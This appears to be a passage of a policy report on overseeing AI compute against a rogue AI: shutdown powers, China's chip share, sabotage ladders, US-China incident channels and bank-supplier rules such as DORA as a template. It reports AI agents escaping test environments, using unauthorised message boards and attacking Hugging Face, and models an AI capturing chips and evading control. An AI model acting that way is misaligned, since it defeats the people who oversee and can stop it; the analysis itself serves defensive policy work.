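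Owners also have a lot to lose in a disaster. Amazon had about $159 billion at stake in Anthropic, and its cloud business would suffer if customers blamed it for hosting a rogue AI. In the calculation above, these potential losses are enough to make Amazon act on a fairly likely threat, but not on an unlikely but very harmful one, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Knowledge also helps only if the people who have it are looking for safety problems. An engineer whose job is to make Claude run faster on Amazon's chips may never read the records of what Claude's agents did. Providers negotiated their access to learn about models and sell more computing, but they could add safety terms to the same contracts. For example, a contract could require the developer to report any agent that leaves its test environment and let the provider's security staff read the relevant logs.

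### What an independent party would need

An independent overseer would need records that no single provider has. Anthropic's work runs on chips from at least four companies, so only someone with usage figures from all of them could tell whether the total matched what Anthropic reported. The overseer would also need logs of agents' actions (including during tests), the results of pre-release tests, and the supply contract terms on who may switch off what.

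It would then need the power to do three things:

1. Order a developer to stop a particular model, training run or type of access.
2. Order every provider that runs the model to stop it too, including any copies it runs for its own customers.
3. Publish its reasons, at least once the danger has passed.

No existing arrangement combines these powers with independence. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who would see a lot, but the promise doesn't let them stop anything. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but its members sit on the board of the foundation that controls the company. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor and could presumably choose a more agreeable one next time.

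Money would matter as much as legal powers. An overseer could not depend on fees from companies it might stop, and its staff could not own shares in them. Providers would also obey faster if they didn't lose rent by doing so. A levy on computing bills could pay for this. Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it would lose about $1.3 billion in a week without any. A 2% levy on the $70.7 billion in computing bills due over the following year would raise about $1.4 billion, enough to compensate Anthropic for one mistaken week-long shutdown.

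The overseer would be harder to make independent of governments, since only a government could give it legal force. In February 2026, the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security during a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. A government in such a dispute could misuse a general power to switch off an AI company. As with a joint cut-off, each shutdown could lapse unless a court extends it, which would keep officials from gaining a permanent hold over the developer.

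## Does rival states' compute count on the defenders' side?

China has between 5% and 14% of the world's AI compute, depending on whether the count includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At that share, defenders would normally outnumber a rogue AI whether China helped them, stayed neutral or lost its chips to the AI. If China's share reached about 20%, its choice could decide the contest. That could also happen at a lower share if the defenders could use only a small part of their own compute.

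### How much compute does China have?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and that their share had been falling. The figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, but not smuggled chips or foreign cloud computing.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts those as well and arrives at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

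| Source of compute | H100e | Running total as a share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 2.3% |
| Huawei's chips | 701,000 | 5.8% |
| Other Chinese makers' chips | 203,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 14.2% |

The first two rows cover roughly what Epoch AI counted, and the two estimates nearly agree on them. Most of the gap between 5% and 14% therefore comes from what each estimate counts, although the last two rows are also the least certain.

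American export controls have banned sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, but reselling them inside China is legal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with public allegations about missing or diverted chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, half of it from one case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Allowing for false allegations and undetected smuggling gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gives 700,000.

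The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, which count as about 2.5 H100e each.

Customs records suggest a Chinese share of about 10% since 2022, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These records track where chips arrive rather than who bought them, so they may include some smuggled chips. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The customs figure is close to the 9.1% that ChinaTalk's numbers imply for chips physically in China.

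Rented compute is the hardest part to estimate, and ChinaTalk puts it between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. These chips also appear in the ownership figures of the companies that rent them out, so adding them to China's total counts them twice.

A second analysis by ChinaTalk started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and also reached 2.8 million H100e. It estimated that this work needs at least 558,000 H100e and assumed that only 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. The total would be 1.9 million if 30% were busy and 5.6 million if 10% were, so the agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence that either is right.

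### Is China's share likely to grow?

Chinese factories can't keep up with the growth in world supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia. The main bottleneck is fast memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

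Chinese data centres are correspondingly small. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia held about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, about 7% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 by early 2028. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would add roughly 80,000 H100e.

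If the world's stock grew from 20 million to 50 million H100e, China would need another 3 million to keep a 10% share, more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026. It would need another 8 million to reach 20%. Smuggling at the 2025 rate wouldn't close that gap, so reaching 20% would probably require the United States to allow large sales of advanced chips. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 to China.

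American policy on rented chips has moved the other way. For years Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. On 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The department also claims that its 2023 rules already banned these rentals, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

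### Counting China's compute three ways

In the earlier example, the world had 100 units of compute, of which a rogue AI controlled 5. Suppose that China holds 10 of the other 95. The second column of results shows the balance after the AI has also captured a non-Chinese holder with 25 units:

| What China's chips do | Before the capture | After the capture |
|---|---|---|
| Help the defenders | 95 to 5 (19 to 1) | 70 to 30 (2.3 to 1) |
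| Stay out | 85 to 5 (17 to 1) | 60 to 30 (2 to 1) |
| Work for the AI | 85 to 15 (5.7 to 1) | 60 to 40 (1.5 to 1) |

The defenders stay ahead in every case. The two ratios in the bottom row would be 9 to 1 and 1.9 to 1 if China held 5 units, and 4.3 to 1 and 1.3 to 1 if it held 14. Before the capture, losing China's help weakens the defenders much less than losing one company the size of Google.

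To find the share at which China's choice would decide who is ahead, let *D* be the defenders' compute if China helps and *R* the AI's. The AI draws level when China's compute equals:

if China stays out: *D* − *R*

if the AI gets China's chips: (*D* − *R*) ÷ 2

After the capture, these thresholds are 40 and 20 units. Without a capture they are 90 and 45, far above any plausible Chinese share.

These thresholds assume that the defenders use all their chips. If they could use only a tenth, as in the earlier example, the AI would need only about 4 more units to match them, and China has more than that. But the chips in Chinese data centres would be busy too. If the AI got into those data centres and could also use only a tenth of China's 10 units, the defenders would still lead by 8.5 units to 6.

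The ratios don't adjust for differences in the quality of compute, so they probably overstate China's effective compute. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed in practice than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature.

### Would China help?

The main argument for counting China as a defender is that a rogue AI would threaten every government. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state that loses control of its AI threatens the security of all states. Xi Jinping told President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China would also have trouble defending itself alone, since a rogue AI in an American company could start with more compute than all of China has.

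But sharing an interest doesn't mean either government would believe the other in an emergency. Suppose American officials warned China that a rogue AI was hiding in Chinese data centres and asked China to shut some of them down. China would lose the use of those chips if it agreed, and might suspect that the warning was a mistake or a way to find out what the data centres were doing.

Some invented numbers show how much this suspicion matters. Say Chinese officials think there is a 1% chance in any month that such an AI exists. They expect the Americans to warn them in 90% of real cases, but also to send a false warning in 5% of the months when there is no such AI. The chance that a warning is true is then:

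(1% × 90%) ÷ (1% × 90% + 99% × 5%) = 15%

If China could check the evidence well enough to cut false warnings to 0.5%, the chance would rise to 65%. A warning with network addresses and copies of the AI's programs would therefore be far more useful than a phone call. But sending that evidence might reveal flaws in American systems that China could exploit. American officials would have the same difficulty judging whether a warning from Beijing was true.

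One side might also hope to gain from the other's trouble. If an AI wrecked a quarter of the world's compute, all of it American, China's share would rise from 10% to only about 13%. China would be more tempted to copy the rogue AI's weights, since the model could be better than any Chinese company's. A government would have to be very confident to run that model, but Hendrycks and colleagues think rivalry could push officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind.

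### Threatening each other's data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers can restrain each other without trust because they are already in a position called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals are in danger whether or not it controls the AI, so they will sabotage the project before it succeeds. States will hold back because they expect this.

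They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. spying on the developers
2. secretly damaging training runs or making chips fail more often
3. openly attacking data centres or their power plants through their computer systems
4. bombing them
5. attacking targets unrelated to AI

They think defence is impractical. Missiles could hit data centres above ground, and building underground would take three to five times as long.

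A rival state could help regardless of how many chips it has. If a rogue AI locked a cloud company out of its own data centres, another government might be able to cut the power. In the earlier example, the defenders' advantage rose from 2.3:1 to 14:1 when neither side could use the captured chips. Concentration would help the defenders in this one case, because a concentrated fleet is easier to target than chips scattered over thousands of sites.

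Rival states would have difficulty knowing when to act. OpenAI's own security monitoring did not raise the alarm until six days after Hugging Face had shut out the agents in July, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know less than the company. Sabotage also works best against a project that is still in one place. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that people may not be able to regain control once a single powerful AI has escaped.

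Secret sabotage could also make an emergency worse. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in attacks that leave few signs, because such attacks cause less diplomatic damage. But a company whose chips started failing while it was hunting a rogue AI would not know whether the AI or a foreign government was responsible, and the sabotage might disable the chips it was using for the hunt.

To reduce such mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means. They also propose inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. AI systems might eventually inspect a data centre's code and report only whether it complied with the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets. Such inspections would also make a warning easier to check.

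### The US-China incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have started to set up a way to warn each other. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). After Xi and Trump met in Washington later that month, both sides announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and promised another round of the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in that the White House refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese text refers to AI.

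Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly what kind of incident would call for an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

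Trump and Xi added one commitment at the Shenzhen summit, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That doesn't oblige either side to shut down a dangerous system. Trump also spoke against global AI rules at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

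UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the China-US AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, still said it was due that month. It is unclear whether it took place.

The dialogue is tied to trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the American rule on rented chips just before the summit. Neither government has said whether the dialogue would continue if the trade talks broke down.

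### A separate set of chips and software

China's compute might be worth more than its size suggests if it survived a failure that disabled most other chips. Huawei's AI chips run on its own software, CANN, so a flaw in Nvidia's drivers would probably not affect them. If such a flaw gave an AI control of every Nvidia chip, about 7 million of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 would be left. Huawei's 701,000 would then be 10% of the remaining compute, up from 3.5% of the total.

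China doesn't have a fully separate system, though. By ChinaTalk's count, about half of the compute physically in China comes from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's. Owners of smuggled chips can't expect service from Nvidia, so they may be slower to repair a flaw. Huawei also uses MegaRAC, the server management software with the severe flaw disclosed in 2025. Its best chip that year contained parts made by TSMC and South Korean memory makers, according to Epoch AI.

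Independence also limits what outsiders can do. If Nvidia's chips had a remote off-switch, it wouldn't work on Huawei's, so only people in China could stop an AI that was running on them. As Chinese companies replace foreign chips with their own, their compute becomes a better reserve if China is helping, but if China isn't, outsiders will find it harder to stop a rogue AI running there.

### Other states

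Countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the compute sold since 2022, according to the customs-based estimates. Much of it belongs to or serves American companies, as will some of the planned capacity in the Gulf, so a count of who would help should mostly group it with those companies. A host government could still refuse to let a foreign owner shut down a site, or force a reluctant owner to do so. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so the government would at least know what it was hosting.

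Russia, Iran and North Korea face the same American restrictions as China, and probably have too little compute to change any of the ratios above. They matter more if a rogue AI needs only a refuge. A restricted company can rent up to 750 H100s without triggering the new American rule, which could run 25 copies of a large model at about 30 chips per copy. A government that thought it could use such an AI against its enemies might leave it running, and would not be bound by any agreement between Washington and Beijing.

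## Can bank rules for critical cloud suppliers be a model for compute?

The European Union and the United Kingdom now supervise some of the cloud companies that banks depend on, including four of the five hyperscalers. Their rules on inspections, records and testing would give an overseer of AI compute a good start. But the rules are meant to keep services running, while defenders facing a rogue AI may need to shut services down. The EU's rules also don't cover technology that a company supplies to its own group, and Google's and Meta's AI labs get most of their chips this way.

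### The problem with checking only the banks

Financial supervisors used to rely on banks to check their own suppliers. That works less well when many banks use the same cloud. Each bank may have a sensible plan to move elsewhere after a failure, but the plans might not work if all the banks tried to move at once. A single bank can't see this from its own records, and supervisors had no general right to inspect the cloud company.

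Supplier failures are common. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29%, or roughly 980, began with an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Cyberattacks caused about 10% of all incidents. Two-thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption.

### How the EU supervises a critical supplier

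The EU's answer is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation 2022/2554), which has applied since January 2025. Three European authorities enforce this part of it: one for banks (EBA), one for insurers and pension funds (EIOPA) and one for securities markets (ESMA). They begin by deciding which technology suppliers are critical. Under Article 31, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they consider:

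- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important the financial firms that use it are
- how much those firms rely on it for critical functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace

The supplier has six weeks to respond to the assessment. If the three authorities designate it, one of them becomes its lead overseer. They pick the authority responsible for the financial firms that together hold the most assets among the supplier's customers, so the EBA would normally oversee a cloud used mainly by large banks.

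The lead overseer can ask for contracts, security audits and incident reports. The supplier may decline a simple request, but it must comply with a formal decision. Inspectors can enter its offices and data centres and seal records, and in an emergency they can arrive without notice. Within three months of an inspection, the overseer makes recommendations, for example on installing security fixes or contract terms that could create a single point of failure. The supplier then has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why not.

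The overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information, resists an inspection or fails to report on what it has done about the recommendations. The fine can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months:

largest total fine = 1% × (annual turnover ÷ 365) × 182.5 = 0.5% of annual turnover

A company with a turnover of $100 billion would pay up to $2.7 million a day and $500 million in total. The EU's list names regional subsidiaries of the big clouds, so the fines could be much smaller if the authorities counted only a subsidiary's turnover.

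The overseer can't fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but it can publish the refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

### What EU oversight has produced so far

On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies, using registers of financial firms' technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, along with IBM, data-centre operators and telecoms companies. The parent companies of the four clouds owned about 60% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta, the neoclouds, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

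By May 2026 the authorities had set up joint examination teams, according to Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*. No fine or refused recommendation appears to have become public since the designations. The overseer normally has to publish both, so there have probably been none. It may have issued recommendations that suppliers accepted, since it doesn't have to publish those.

On 31 July 2026 the authorities also issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier AI models, but it placed no new legal duties on the companies that supply those models (Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*).

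### The British version

Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury designates critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise them together. Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* summarises the criteria for designation as how many financial firms depend on the supplier, how much its services matter, and anything else that could make a failure systemic.

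The regulators' rules came into force on 1 January 2025 but applied to nobody until the Treasury made its first designations. *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year with no firms* (MLex) reported that there were still none as the first anniversary approached. The Treasury designated the UK or European subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle from 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*), bringing the total to nine.

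Tech Monitor reports that designated companies have to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The regulators can also write and enforce rules for them, which is stronger than the EU's power to recommend. But oversight covers only the resilience of services supplied to British financial firms, according to the FCA's announcement, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). A data centre full of AI chips would fall outside this oversight if no such firm used it.

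None of the nine is primarily an AI developer, but one could be added. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. The committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. Designating a frontier developer would give British regulators information about it without a new law, but only about the services it sells to financial firms.

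### Which compute holders would qualify?

A simple rule for compute might designate any company that owns more than 5% of the world's supply. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, this would cover Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Oracle, at about 5%, could fall on either side of the threshold because of estimation error. The rule would miss OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips, so regulators would have to count use as well as ownership.

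DORA sets no fixed share at which a supplier counts as critical. One of its criteria is how hard the supplier would be to replace, which suits compute well because nobody could quickly replace a campus like Amazon's in Indiana. It also counts the services of a whole corporate group together, so a company can't avoid being designated by splitting its fleet among subsidiaries.

A compute regime should not copy DORA's exemption for companies that supply technology within their own group. The exemption makes sense for a bank's IT department, which the bank's supervisor already oversees. But a compute regime with the same exemption would cover the chips Google rents to Anthropic and not those it gives to DeepMind, and it would leave out most of Meta's fleet.

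The biggest shared dependency may be Nvidia, because most AI compute depends on its chips and drivers. Regulators looking for single points of failure would probably designate Nvidia as critical before most cloud companies.

### Registers of dependencies

DORA's registers are probably the easiest part to transfer. Each developer would list its suppliers, the number of chips it uses at each site, and the systems that control those chips. Each cloud company would list its main software and hardware suppliers. An overseer with all the lists could see, for example, that three apparently independent clouds used the same server management software. Finding shared components could help more than adding holders, since one shared flaw can undo the benefit of having many holders.

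The bank rules already cover more than direct suppliers. Huertas and Schmidt, two lawyers at PwC Legal, point out in *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* that the EU list includes data-centre and telecoms companies that the listed clouds also rely on. A bank that uses two clouds may therefore depend on a single building or cable that both clouds share.

Getting accurate records has been harder. Malta's regulator found that some financial firms had included only some of the required terms in their supplier contracts, and a few had no formal contract at all, according to Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026). Compute should be easier in one respect, because five developers use a large part of the world's AI compute, whereas the incident figures imply that DORA covers about 18,800 firms. But a complete list of where the chips are and how to control them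 would be very useful to a rogue AI, so the overseer would have to protect it at least as well as the companies protect their own systems.

### Tests that end with a shutdown

Huertas and Schmidt advise banks to rehearse the ways a cloud could fail, including the loss of a region, a control-plane fault and a break-in to the identity system. All three would be useful tests for compute. A bank passes if it can keep serving customers, but a compute holder would also have to show that it could stop an AI that had taken over some of its machines, and do so without using the systems the AI controlled.

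An overseer could score the result by how much work the AI could have done before it lost the chips:

captured compute = number of chips × hours until the operator regains control

An AI that takes 17,000 H100e gets about 2.4 million chip-hours if the operator needs six days to stop it, but only 17,000 if the operator needs one hour. Regulators could limit this figure, much as banks limit how long a service may be down. Testing this would need careful isolation, since several of the agent incidents of 2026 began as tests.

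### What would companies have to report?

DORA judges an incident mainly by its effect on financial firms and their customers. That threshold would miss much of what matters for compute. OpenAI says the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not affect its products, so a rule based on disrupted service might not have required OpenAI to report anything.

Compute holders would need to report unauthorised use even when nobody lost service, such as when an agent leaves its test environment or a job gets around a limit on chips. They would also need to report cases where they stopped the AI in time. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards for weeks before the attack, and an outside overseer with reports from several developers might have taken this more seriously than OpenAI did.

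A threshold based on size would still leave gaps. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, observed that disruptive incidents had come from suppliers that were not on the EU list. Such gaps may be tolerable in finance, because a small supplier's failure usually does limited harm. They are more dangerous in compute if a rogue AI needs only a foothold at one small supplier.

### Exit plans

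DORA requires banks to plan how they would leave a supplier that runs critical functions, and their contracts must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. Copying that clause into contracts for AI compute would be a mistake unless it had an emergency exception, because a cloud company that had promised a developer months of continued service could hardly switch off the machines the developer was using within the hour.

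Exit plans would be more useful for the developer's customers. Suppose shutting down a widely used model for a day costs its customers $1 billion, and letting a real rogue AI continue would cost $100 billion. Shutting it down is worthwhile if the chance of a real threat is above 1%. If customers could move half their work to another company's model, the cost would fall to $500 million and the threshold to 0.5%, so an overseer could act on weaker evidence.

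There might be no chips available for some of that work. Other developers' chips are usually busy, and in a suspected capture the overseer would want to keep the affected chips off until engineers had checked them. A realistic plan would have to list the customers, such as hospitals, that get the remaining capacity first.

### Captured chips and a provider's own AI

DORA does cover security. The overseer examines how a supplier handles physical security, responds to cyberattacks and installs security fixes, so it could press Microsoft about a flaw like the one Mollema found in Entra ID. That would help against a rogue AI too. But the examination focuses on services to financial firms, so an AI that quietly took over chips in a training cluster without disrupting any bank would mostly be outside its scope.

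DORA is also slow. The overseer has up to three months after an inspection to make recommendations, and the supplier then has 60 days to answer, so five months may pass before the supplier agrees to fix a problem. By comparison, the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about three days.

The regime's strongest power lets regulators order banks to stop using a cloud provider. If the provider's own AI went rogue, that order wouldn't switch off the chips running the AI. A compute regime would need the power to order the provider itself to isolate or stop particular machines within hours.

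### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers some of what DORA leaves out. Developers of the most capable models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

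| | DORA | AI Act, for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Technology suppliers critical to EU finance | Developers that offer such models in the EU |
| How they qualify | Likely harm from a failure, and difficulty of replacement | Presumed above 10^25 training operations, or by Commission decision |
| Main concern | Continuity and security of services | Risks from the model itself |
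| Strongest measure | Ordering banks to stop using a service | Requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Largest fine | 0.5% of annual turnover over six months | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and its largest fine would be six times DORA's for a company with the same turnover. This puts it in a better position than a bank regulator to deal with a developer's misbehaving AI. But withdrawing a model from the European market doesn't stop copies that the developer runs elsewhere. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover some uses inside the developer, where the most capable models are usually used first.

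The Act doesn't cover a cloud company merely because it rents out chips, so CoreWeave could hold hundreds of thousands of them without any duty under this part of the Act. Even if the EU applied both laws vigorously, nobody would be responsible for checking whether an intruder could take over a large fleet of AI chips that served no bank.

### Do regulators have the right people?

Few staff at financial regulators have run a large AI cluster. DORA partly addresses this by creating joint teams from European and national authorities and requiring expertise in technology and operational risk. An overseer of compute would also need people who could recognise a disguised AI job and read AI agents' records for signs of deception. AI companies are competing for the same people and can pay them more. METR and Britain's AISI have some of this expertise, although mostly in testing models rather than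 running clouds.

Regulators may also be too slow for the industry. The UK took three years from passing its law to designating the first supplier. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it would grow almost 16-fold in that time. A compute regime would need a list that its overseer could update every few months, perhaps from the companies' own registers.

### Reaching across borders

Most of the chips and the people who control them are in the United States. A European bank can keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier has an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. This gives the authorities a local company to deal with, but the engineers who run the control plane may still be abroad. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported in January that European control over the cloud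 companies could remain limited.

The authorities can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the host country doesn't object. EU and British regulators signed an agreement that month on how to cooperate, but it is not binding, and inspectors would normally give three to six weeks' notice, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. The agreement also provides for prompt alerts in emergencies, which would be more useful against a rogue AI.

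Europe's rules work because cloud companies want European banks as customers. The EU could likewise use access to its market to win concessions from AI companies, but it couldn't inspect a data centre in Indiana without the owner's consent. Only the United States could run a regime that covered most of the world's compute, but its 2026 accord with AI companies is voluntary.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

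Compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from small companies. If meeting the rules cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $100 billion in revenue and 2% for a neocloud with $1 billion. Large providers could also advertise their designation as a sign of quality. DORA lets suppliers apply for designation, and the FCA stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation, perhaps to discourage such advertising.

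Designating only critical suppliers limits the problem, since small ones avoid the cost. But the small providers, where a rogue AI might look for its first chips, then get the least scrutiny. Britain's list shows that a regulator can choose by function as well as size, because it includes Form3, a payments company far smaller than the cloud giants. A compute regime could likewise place heavy duties on large fleets and critical suppliers, and only a few cheap ones on everyone else. These could include reporting unauthorised use and keeping a way to switch off machines without relying on the control plane.
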